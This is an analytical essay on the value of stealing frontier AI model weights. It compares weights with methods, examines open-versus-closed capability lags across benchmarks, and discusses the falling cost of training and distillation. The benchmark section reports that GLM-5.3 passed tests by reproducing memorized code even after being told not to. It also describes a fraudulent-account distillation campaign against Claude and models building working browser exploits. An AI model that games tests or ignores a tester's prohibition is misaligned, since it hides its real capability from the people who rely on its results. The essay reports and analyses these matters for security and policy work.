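The value of the theft depends on how much more uplift the leader's model gives than the follower's, and therefore on how much uplift increases per point of capability. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate this increase from Anthropic's models, which gained 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI gave engineers no uplift at the start of that period and a fourfold uplift at the end, productivity rose by about 9% per point. At that rate, a model eight points better gives twice the uplift, and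 stealing it produces a lasting gain of eight points, the same as the original gap.

The paper acknowledges that this estimate is generous. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic staff's reports about themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes human tasks, which are only part of research. The worked example with uplifts of 1.1 and 1.3 corresponds to an increase of about 2% per point, and the one with uplifts of 2 and 5 to about 12%.

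The research view is strongest if progress can feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which better AI is enough to make progress faster and faster, even if the developer gets no more staff or training computation. Their condition for this multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed one:

1. The growth in algorithmic efficiency that each 1% of growth in research effort supports. They take this to be 1%, because both have roughly tripled each year.
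2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, which is the least certain of the three.
3. The increase in capability from more efficient algorithms, which they put at 6.5. In practice, making algorithms ten times as efficient adds about 15 ECI points.

With 1 and 6.5 filled in, the missing number has to exceed 1/6.5, so an extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than about 15% for the loop to sustain itself. The generous estimate is 9%, so the loop doesn't seem to sustain itself yet, though the paper notes signs that it is strengthening. In a note that METR (2026) published, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

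By the same numbers, the simple model seems to overstate what a theft adds. Capability comes from better algorithms and from more training computation, and an AI researcher directly speeds up only the algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that adds about seven ECI points a year. Training computation has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which adds about ten. The total of 17 is close to the 15 points a year that Epoch AI observes. If research uplift multiplies only the seven points from algorithms, the lasting gains in the two worked examples fall from 1.5 points to 0.6 and from 12 points to seven.

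An acceleration might also run out. AI may be good at improving some parts of training and poor at others, in which case the parts it can't improve eventually hold back the rest. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, software that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". A thief could make its gains from the spurt early, and the leader's lead, measured in points, could still stop shrinking.

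### The thief needs chips

One objection is that a follower may lack the computing power to use a stolen model for research at scale. Running a single copy is fairly cheap. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria cites an estimate that Kimi K3, an open-weight model with over two trillion parameters, needs about a dozen AI chips and a couple of million dollars. That might be enough for a criminal gang looking for software vulnerabilities, but replacing a laboratory's research staff would take many copies running all the time.

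Jordan Schneider makes the same point about whole economies in the podcast. He says there is ten times as much computing power outside China as inside it, so with equally good models the rest of the world could run ten times as many AI agents. He gave this figure in conversation rather than as a measurement, and it can't be used to work out how many chips any particular Chinese company has. But it shows why two developers with the same model may not get the same research uplift.

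AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. If a follower's experiments already queue for chips, a cleverer model will mostly lengthen the queue, although it might improve the choice of experiments. Economists have tried to estimate how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experimental computation, but the results are inconclusive.

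The best reply is that a better model gets more out of the same chips. The paper's figures, which rest on studies from 2023 and are out of date, imply that one copy of a model eight points better can do the work of three to 11 copies of the thief's own model. The thief should therefore still prefer the stolen model if it takes twice as much compute to run, but may be better off with more copies of its own if the stolen one takes ten times as much.

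How much this speeds up the thief's research depends on how important AI labour is to that research. In the paper's model, the effect is proportional to the share of the research budget spent on running AI. There is no public data on that share, so these figures are only illustrative. A follower that spends 20% of its research budget this way would get a lasting gain of about two to five points from a model eight points better. If it can spare only 5%, the gain is between half a point and one point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, so even the leaders are only beginning to spend heavily on running AI for research.

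Aschenbrenner thinks China could outbuild the US despite a shortage of chips, because it would find it much easier to build a 100-gigawatt cluster. In that case, a theft that only brought its models level with American ones might be enough for China to win. Zakaria raises the possibility that Chinese developers are already using computing power in Malaysia. The objection therefore applies most clearly to a small state or a criminal group, and less clearly to China, the follower that American officials worry about most.

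### Weights or methods

Another objection is that someone who wants to do AI research faster should steal the leader's research rather than its weights. Weights reveal a model's architecture and some of the techniques behind it, but they don't include the training code, the data or the record of what the leader tried and abandoned. The thief gets a capable assistant, but it may not be able to explain how it was developed.

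*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), distinguishes stealing a model from stealing a method. A stolen model is useful immediately, without further research, while a stolen method gives what the report calls a "generative advantage", because the thief can use it in every model it trains from then on. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the idea before its publication wouldn't have had a model to run, but could have made every later model much more useful.

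Aschenbrenner thinks weights will matter enormously once a model can automate AI research. But he thought methods were more urgent to protect when he was writing, because developers were already working out the techniques that would lead to such a model. He estimates that stealing these techniques would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster at least ten times as large.

Cunningham and colleagues use a relationship in which ten times the computing power is worth about 15 ECI points. An advantage that large is hard to reconcile with a follower only eight points behind, because the gap reflects all the leader's advantages, including its chips. If the leader used three times as much computing power for training as the follower, that alone would explain about seven of the eight points, leaving one for better methods. Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading developers had already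 stopped publishing their advances, and he expected American ones to pull years ahead if they could keep their methods secret. A lead that long would have made the methods worth far more than one point. They could also be worth more than the one-point estimate if the follower made up for weaker methods by training on the leader's outputs, or if the leader has discoveries that it hasn't yet used in a finished model.

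Methods also go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a secret is worth having only until someone else discovers it or a better technique replaces it, which may take weeks or years. A method therefore has something like its own match time. It is also worth little to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to use it. Stolen methods let a thief do more with its computing power, but they don't eliminate a shortage of it. A terrorist group would usually prefer the weights, while a well-equipped AI company might prefer the methods.

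A thief may be able to take both the weights and the methods. Weights are large files that a company can keep on a few well-guarded servers, but methods are in code, documents and people's heads, and some of the most important are simple enough to explain over the phone. Banerjee suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the methods too. If so, some of the apparent benefit of stealing the weights would come from the methods, and thieves could still get that benefit even if the company protected its weights perfectly.

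The thief could also use the model to rediscover methods it had failed to steal, but the model would have to be a better AI researcher than Claude was in 2026. METR concluded that year that Claude couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training at Anthropic on its own. For now, a thief with the weights but not the methods would depend mainly on its own researchers.

Anthropic evidently thinks its methods would help competitors. In the published version of the review, it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish said that the information was commercially sensitive and that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The redactions make it harder for outsiders to check how much of the speed-up comes from the model, which someone could steal, and how much comes from what Anthropic's researchers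 have learned about using it.

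## Are followers matching models sooner or falling further behind?

A stolen model directly helps the thief for at most one match time, so it matters whether match times are getting shorter. Published measurements seem to conflict. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag in early 2026 than over the previous three years. A comparison of 17 benchmarks also found that the lag had been growing since January 2025 and was nearly twice as long on tests with private questions as on public ones.

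A large part of the explanation is that these researchers timed different things.

### The first model of each era

Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover every model since 2022, because developers improve on a benchmark until the strong models all score too close to the top to be distinguished. So they divide the period into three eras, choose benchmarks that suited each one, rescale the results so that the era's best is 100, and average them.

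They then time how long open models took to match each era's first important closed model. In the early era, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while Meta's Llama 2, the first open model to come anywhere near it, scored 39.9. No open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The reasoning era began with o1-preview, and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 caught up after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

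These are match times, the right measure for estimating how long a theft helps. But there are only three, and at least two depend heavily on a choice.

The match time depends on which model is chosen as the target. Cloutier and colleagues start the era with Opus 4.5, because most experts they know of credit it with making agents reliable. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and did better on the same tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the match time falls from 8.5 months to six, well short of a halving.

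The answer also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The original R1 matched o1-preview on several tests after 4.3 months, but was still 12.1 points behind on the SemiAnalysis tests. If the original R1 counts as a match, the lag was 4.3 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 or six months in the agent era, which would mean followers have become slightly slower.

The first model of an era is also an unusual target, since people remember it for being a big jump. Later models in the same era may be easier or harder to match, and a thief in the middle of an era would take one of those. We also can't compare the sizes of the jumps, because 12 points on the reasoning tests and 12 points on the agent tests measure different things. Open models might therefore have closed the third gap sooner because they were improving faster or because the gap was smaller.

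According to Cloutier and colleagues, a new closed model came out every 213 days on average in the early era, every 120 days in the reasoning era, and every 51 days in the agent era. At the reasoning era's pace, the leading companies would release about two more models in 8.5 months. At the agent era's pace, they would release nearly three in 4.8 months. So the follower matches its target sooner but finds more new models ahead of it. That doesn't prove it is further behind, since frequent releases tend to be smaller steps, but it helps explain why people can disagree about whether followers are catching up or falling behind over the same period.

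### Averaging over levels and over days

Epoch AI scores all the models on one scale, the ECI, and averages over many comparisons. In October 2025 it estimated that the lag since January 2023 had averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its average for early 2026, four months, looks slightly longer.

For the October figure, Epoch measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each capability level, then averaged these match times. For the May figure, it measured, for each day, how long it had been since the closed frontier was no better than that day's best open model, then averaged these standing lags.

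The two calculations give the same answer only when a follower stays a steady distance behind. Averaging over levels leaves out those that open models haven't reached yet, and it gives more weight to periods when models improved quickly, because those periods cover more levels. The rise from 3.5 months to four could come entirely from the change in method, and the earlier confidence interval includes four.

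The average gap in points also seems to have widened slightly, from seven in October (0 to 14) to eight in May, but Epoch had not yet been able to score several new open models in October. The best open model it had scored was the May 2025 version of R1, at 139.6, about ten points below GPT-5. By May 2026 Epoch had re-estimated all the scores and added more models, including a July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3, which got 145.8. On these newer scores, open models were about four points behind when GPT-5 came out, rather than ten.

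### What counts as equal

The four-month figure depends on Epoch's lenient test for whether two models are equally good. Epoch repeatedly draws a random sample of its benchmark results and re-estimates every model's score from that sample. An open model counts as matching an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

Llama 3.1 405B shows how generous this is. In the October edition it scored 128.05, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, scored 130. Epoch couldn't be confident that Claude was better, so it rated the two on a par, and open models had no lag for seven weeks in the summer of 2024. If a match required a higher score, Llama 3.1 would still have been behind GPT-4o, which scored 128.42 and had come out 71 days earlier. Raschka, who uses a different index and doesn't allow for uncertainty, also gives Llama 3.1 a lag of 71 days.

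A model with few benchmark results has a very uncertain score, which makes the test easier to pass. Open models can therefore look closer to the frontier simply because fewer people have tested them.

The strict test gives six months instead of four, and six months fits the measured eight-point gap better. The leader gains 15 points a year, which is 7.5 points in six months but only five in four months. The six-month figure and the eight-point gap are also both differences between best estimates. The four-month figure comes from a more generous test, so quoting "four months, or eight points" mixes two standards.

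The strict figure is the better starting point for valuing a theft. A thief wants to know when its own model will be as good as the stolen one, and a follower whose model is probably still worse hasn't matched it yet.

### Kimi K2.6, timed three ways

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The scores below, each with Epoch's uncertainty range, come from the May 2026 edition of the ECI.

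| Model | Released | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | 147.3–157.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1–165.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5, which had come out 256 days earlier. GPT-5 therefore had a match time of 8.4 months.

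The standing lag on the same day was much shorter, at 5.0 months. The closed frontier hardly moved for three months after GPT-5. It didn't pass 151.6, the level Kimi K2.6 would later reach, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, 153 days before Kimi K2.6. The two lags differ by 3.4 months, which is the time GPT-5 spent at the front.

Cloutier and colleagues take Opus 4.5 as the target, which gives a third figure of 4.8 months. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on this scale too, that long after Opus 4.5's release. GPT-5 has a match time of 8.4 months, although the two targets are only a tenth of a point apart, far less than Epoch can measure. The match times differ because OpenAI released its model first. A thief who took GPT-5 on its release day would have had 8.4 months before they could download something better, while one who waited for Opus 4.5 would have had less than five months'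 use of an equally capable model.

The capability gap to GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points on the day Kimi K2.6 came out. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the gap to 7.8 points, but none of the figures in months changed.

They are fragile in another way, though, because a small error in one score can move the lag by a whole step when the leader's progress comes in steps. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.7 points lower, well within its range, it would have been just below GPT-5. GPT-5 would then have been the first closed model to pass its level, and its standing lag would have been 8.4 months instead of five. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points higher, it would have beaten Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been 4.3 months, counted from the release of GPT-5.2.

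The next table therefore shows the gap in points over a longer period, within one edition of the scores. It compares important open models, on the days they came out, with a leading closed model of the time.

| Date | Open model | Closed model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | o1 (142.8) | 9.7 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated (142.2) | o3 (147.3) | 5.1 |
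| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3, updated (145.8) | Grok 4 (147.4) | 1.6 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 6.0 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 6.1 |

Open models have closed more than a third of the gap since December 2024, but the gap has almost quadrupled since July 2025. The scores are too uncertain to take the 1.6 very seriously, but the general pattern is that the gap closes and reopens. Cloutier and colleagues describe the history the same way: a leading company jumps ahead, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes until the next jump.

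### Public and private tests

The comparison of 17 benchmarks sets a series of thresholds on each one, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time from when the first closed model crosses a threshold to when the first open model does. This yields about 110 intervals, each dated by the open model's release. Open models were recently four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't look up. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025.

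Each interval measures how long it took to match one score, so a model that improves a lot at once matches old scores along with recent ones. Kimi K2.5 matched a score about ten months old on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, although the model as a whole was less than ten months behind. By contrast, yaroslavvb counts only how long ago a closed model reached the open model's final score, which gives 2 to 3.5 months for recent releases. This partly explains the difference between 3.5 months and four to six.

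It doesn't account for the difference between public and private tests. The usual explanation is that developers, especially those of open models, train on tasks that closely resemble the public benchmarks. Epoch AI agrees and warns that its own figures may therefore understate the gap. Models may also remember the answers. The security company Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model reproduced memorized code even when Irregular forbade it to. Closed models also used remembered code, so this inflates the scores of both open and closed models, but nobody has measured by how much for each.

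Open Chinese models may score worse on private tests because of the servers they run on. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often use other companies' servers rather than the developer's, and those servers sometimes run the models badly.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided this problem by downloading the weights of GLM-5.2 and running them on servers it controlled. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) still found a large difference. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, Opus 4.8 scored 87% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on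 PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

PortBench is both secret and harder than SWE-bench Verified, and difficulty alone can widen the measured gap. On one public mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, leaving little room for a gap. On ExploitBench, a public but difficult hacking test, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. So some of the apparent effect of secrecy may come from public tests that have become too easy. The software a thief wants to break into is both difficult and absent from any published benchmark, so the longer lags are probably the better guide either way.

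Old models raise the opposite problem. yaroslavvb finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then fell steeply, but scores every model on an index built for the models of 2026. Early models do so badly on this index that their order at the bottom is noisy, as yaroslavvb acknowledges. In the October edition of the ECI, the closed frontier passed DeepSeek-V3's level with o1-preview, only 3.5 months before DeepSeek-V3 came out. If the lag was really 3.5 months then, the evidence for a steep fall is much weaker.

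Index makers are trying to fix this. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, which yaroslavvb uses, in November 2026 so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

### One model, six lags

Several groups tested GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release on 16 June 2026. Each lag below is the number of months between the release of the closed model a group found comparable to GLM-5.2 and the release of GLM-5.2 itself. For SemiAnalysis, the lag is measured from the closed model that GLM-5.2 had just passed.

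| Test | Comparable closed model | Months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Agent tests (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| General capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

The longest lag is almost double the shortest, even though everyone tested the same weights. The difference therefore comes from the tests, not from how fast the follower or the leader is moving.

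AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also had them carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. One of these attacks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on the long attacks than on the short tasks, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed the same pattern more strongly. V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best hacking model even when it was new. On yaroslavvb's measure, V4-Pro had the shortest lag on record, 2.2 months.

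AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to take the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. But staying on course through a long operation is a large part of what a state would want from a hacking model, so if the follower's model is weak at this, the follower has more to gain from a theft than the short tasks suggest.

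AISI has the best evidence that the lag has shortened. In its internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind, and the 2026 models were four to seven months behind. AISI used only 70 of its 96 short tasks so that it could compare results over time. Its finding contradicts the 17-benchmark comparison, in which the lag grows over the same period, but AISI tested only hacking. Developers of open models may have worked harder on skills used in hacking, such as programming, than on other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months in a test of whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

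AISI's figures also show how quickly open models matched the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI said it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

### The models that came next

Tests over the next few months partly answered this question. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2's 21% but below the 38% it had measured for Opus 4.8 and the 57% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's general results also varied widely. The analyst firm RedMonk noted that it was level with Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index but only tenth on a separate index of practical agent work, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

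GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. GLM-5.3 also completed 4% of the tasks on a harder internal test, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had completed none. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open model matched it on ExploitBench after about four months.

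Barry's lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, on a version of the ECI made from hacking benchmarks, may not contradict the four months. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from October gives March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had been out for about two months by October, so its lag at release would be about four to five months. If Epoch instead counted back from August, GLM-5.3 would be level only with closed models from the beginning of the year, and its good result on ExploitBench would be an exception.

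GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. But Help Net Security reports that Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models from GPT-5.2 onwards, which dates from December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

By the autumn, the shortest general lags were shorter than ever. Raschka measures 130 days for the original R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, each on the day its weights came out. Lags haven't fallen steadily, though. Llama 3.1 had a lag of only 71 days in 2024, and Amazon's open model Ergo had one of 175 days in December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only a week closer to the frontier at release than Llama 3.1 had been more than two years earlier.

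Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows how a short lag can hide a growing gap. When it was released, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then about two months old. Within days, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the ECI, up from 166 for Fable 5.1. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is about as good as Fable 5.1 on that scale too, Anthropic had opened an eight-point gap with a single release, as large as the average gap in the first five months of the year. By November, a thief would have gained very little from stealing Fable 5.1, but stealing Fable 5.2 would have gained them about as many points as a theft in the spring.

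### How much of the disagreement is real

The answer depends most on the choice of target. Depending on the target, the figure for Kimi K2.6 is 8.4 months or 4.8, and match times either halved between the last two eras or did not. Private tests give a lag about four months longer than public ones, although test difficulty and badly run models may explain part of the difference. Epoch's lenient standard for counting models as equal shortens the lag by two months. More frequent closed releases probably affect the average lag less, but they make a matched model look out of date sooner.

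Unreleased models are harder to account for. If the leading companies now hold back their best models for longer, the true lag has grown more than any of these studies can measure. Developers of open models also have unreleased ones, so the error could go either way.

After allowing for all this, the evidence that match times halve with each era is weak. There is better evidence, mainly from AISI, that open models matched closed ones at hacking a few months sooner in 2026 than in 2025. There is no good evidence that the capability gap has closed for more than a few months at a time. A follower can match each model sooner than the last without closing the gap if the leader gains points just as fast.

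For a thief choosing a target in late 2026, a reasonable estimate is that followers will match a newly released closed model in about four to seven months, or up to ten months for abilities that public tests measure badly. This range is based on past models, so it could be wrong for the newest model if that model is an unusually large jump.

### Open models as a stand-in for a state

All these studies use open models to represent the follower. But people usually worry that a state, most often China, perhaps working with one of its companies, will steal weights, and few worry that Moonshot or Amazon will steal them to release openly.

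A thief already has access to at least the best open model, but the open frontier doesn't show how fast the thief's own engineers work. The best open model on any date comes from whichever developer did best, and a given state's engineers would usually be slower. Before Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, for example, open Chinese models were considerably further behind than open models in general. That may be one reason Epoch's average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, while its average for all open models was 3.5 months in October 2025.

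A state could also have better models than the public does. Developers often release an open model's weights some time after announcing the model, and RedMonk found that this delay has been growing, according to @IT. A government with influence over the developer wouldn't need to wait. Chinese companies may also keep their best models private, as American ones do, though their closed products show little sign of it so far. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, available only through Alibaba's own service, scored 144.9 on the ECI in September 2025, slightly below the open Qwen3 model from July. This comparison doesn't cover models that Alibaba never put on sale, or work for the military.

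The best open models need far more hardware than a weaker thief has, so its real minimum is the best model it can run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. A criminal group limited to such hardware would take longer than Moonshot to match a frontier model, and would gain more from stolen weights if it could find the machines to run them.

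Benchmarks are also an imperfect substitute for real tasks. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly for this reason and partly because of the software around it. Stolen weights wouldn't include that software, so a thief would lose some of Fable's advantage. But if the leader's model is better at real work than its scores suggest, a follower could outscore it on every index and still have a reason to steal it.

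For particular jobs, a model that trails the frontier may still be good enough. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 work backwards to vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working exploits for six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. An attacker who wants to do only this can already download a model capable of it.

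## How much the follower's pace depends on the leader's releases

Nearly all the match times in the previous section are for models that the leader had released. A follower can pay to use a released model and train its own model on the answers. It also learns that the leader's latest idea works, which saves it from spending months on ideas that don't. But a thief might take a model that nobody outside the company has used. Without the theft, the follower would have had to match that model with no example to learn from, which might take far longer than the usual four to seven months.

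How long followers would take to match a secret model depends on how much of their progress comes from copying the leader's releases. If they mostly copy, the model could stay out of their reach for years, but if their own engineers would have made the same progress anyway, keeping it secret doesn't slow them down.

### The falling cost of an old capability

Training a model of any given quality gets much cheaper every year, but this doesn't guarantee that followers will catch up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes two kinds of progress. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the rate at which the training computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Algorithmic progress at the frontier is the rate at which better methods raise the best capability that anyone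 can reach. Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe from release dates, test scores and estimates of computation. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because researchers have to guess what a developer would have achieved with current chips and older methods.

The post estimates only catch-up progress. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, its author took the models that had reached the score with less training computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line through them to see how fast the requirement fell. The slopes varied widely. Their weighted average gives a fall of about 60-fold a year, and their median gives 16-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The standard figure used to be about threefold a year, but that came from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training,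 the first stage of training.

Two of Alibaba's models make the high figures easier to believe. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about one-eleventh of the training computation.

Some of the individual slopes are much harder to believe. At one score, the requirement appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year. The first model in the data to reach that score was xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of computation, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Nobody had made training ten times as efficient in a week. A more economical developer had simply arrived second. (The slope stays very steep even without Grok 3.)

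One reader argued that the results depended too heavily on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, another costly model. The author reran the analysis without them, and the average fell only from 57-fold, the unrounded figure, to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The reader accepted this but still thought that a method with such widely varying results couldn't be reliable. The author replied that the range was a reason to distrust any exact figure, but that most of the slopes were still well above threefold. Their forecasts for the following year were fairly close, with the reader expecting a fall of about 13-fold and the author 20-fold. An Epoch AI newsletter writer, who counts all stages of training, guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

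A rate like this implies a match time. Suppose a follower can afford a tenth of the training computation that the leader used, and its budget doesn't grow. It has to wait until the requirement has fallen tenfold, which takes

12 × log(10) ÷ log(annual fall) months.

The wait is about nine months if the annual fall is 20-fold and 25 months if it is threefold. Across the range of twofold to 200-fold, the wait goes from more than three years down to five months.

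Cheap imitation doesn't close the gap to a leader that keeps improving, though, because the leader benefits from the same improvements, as in the model by Pilz and colleagues. If both budgets grow at the same rate, the follower needs less than nine months to match an AI model, but it needs just as long for every new one, so it stays equally far behind. To get closer, its budget has to grow faster than the leader's, or copying has to get cheaper at an increasing rate.

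Some improvements also help the leader more than the follower. The Epoch AI newsletter describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in very small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much computation. If that pattern holds at the frontier, which nobody has tested directly, a follower with a small budget gains less from the same idea than the leader does.

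Part of the fall in cost comes from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that the newsletter mentions, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the computation to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by a self-described non-expert, argues that, apart from the Transformer and one later correction to how developers sized their models, better core methods have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. The post attributes an important part of the remaining gains to better data, including distilled data. It also treats distillation as the main reason *running* a model of a given quality has become cheaper.

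So the 20-fold figure describes how quickly developers can reproduce a capability when they have a model to learn from. They might be much slower to approach the capabilities of a model that nobody has released.

### What followers take from released models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the most detailed public account of distillation, Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its own model, Claude. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which a developer could use to teach its own model to reason. Others had Claude grade answers, so that it could act as the judge in another model's training. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the developers allegedly got access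 through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

MiniMax's campaign is the clearest sign of how quickly a release can help a follower. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

It is much harder to say how much the developers gained. Anthropic claims that their advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted from American models, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to this. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000, yet Moonshot's and Zhipu's models did better than MiniMax's in the comparisons in the previous section. This isn't strong evidence against Anthropic's claim, because the company could count only the traffic it detected to its own models. Anthropic also uses the claim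 to argue for tighter chip controls, which it has long supported.

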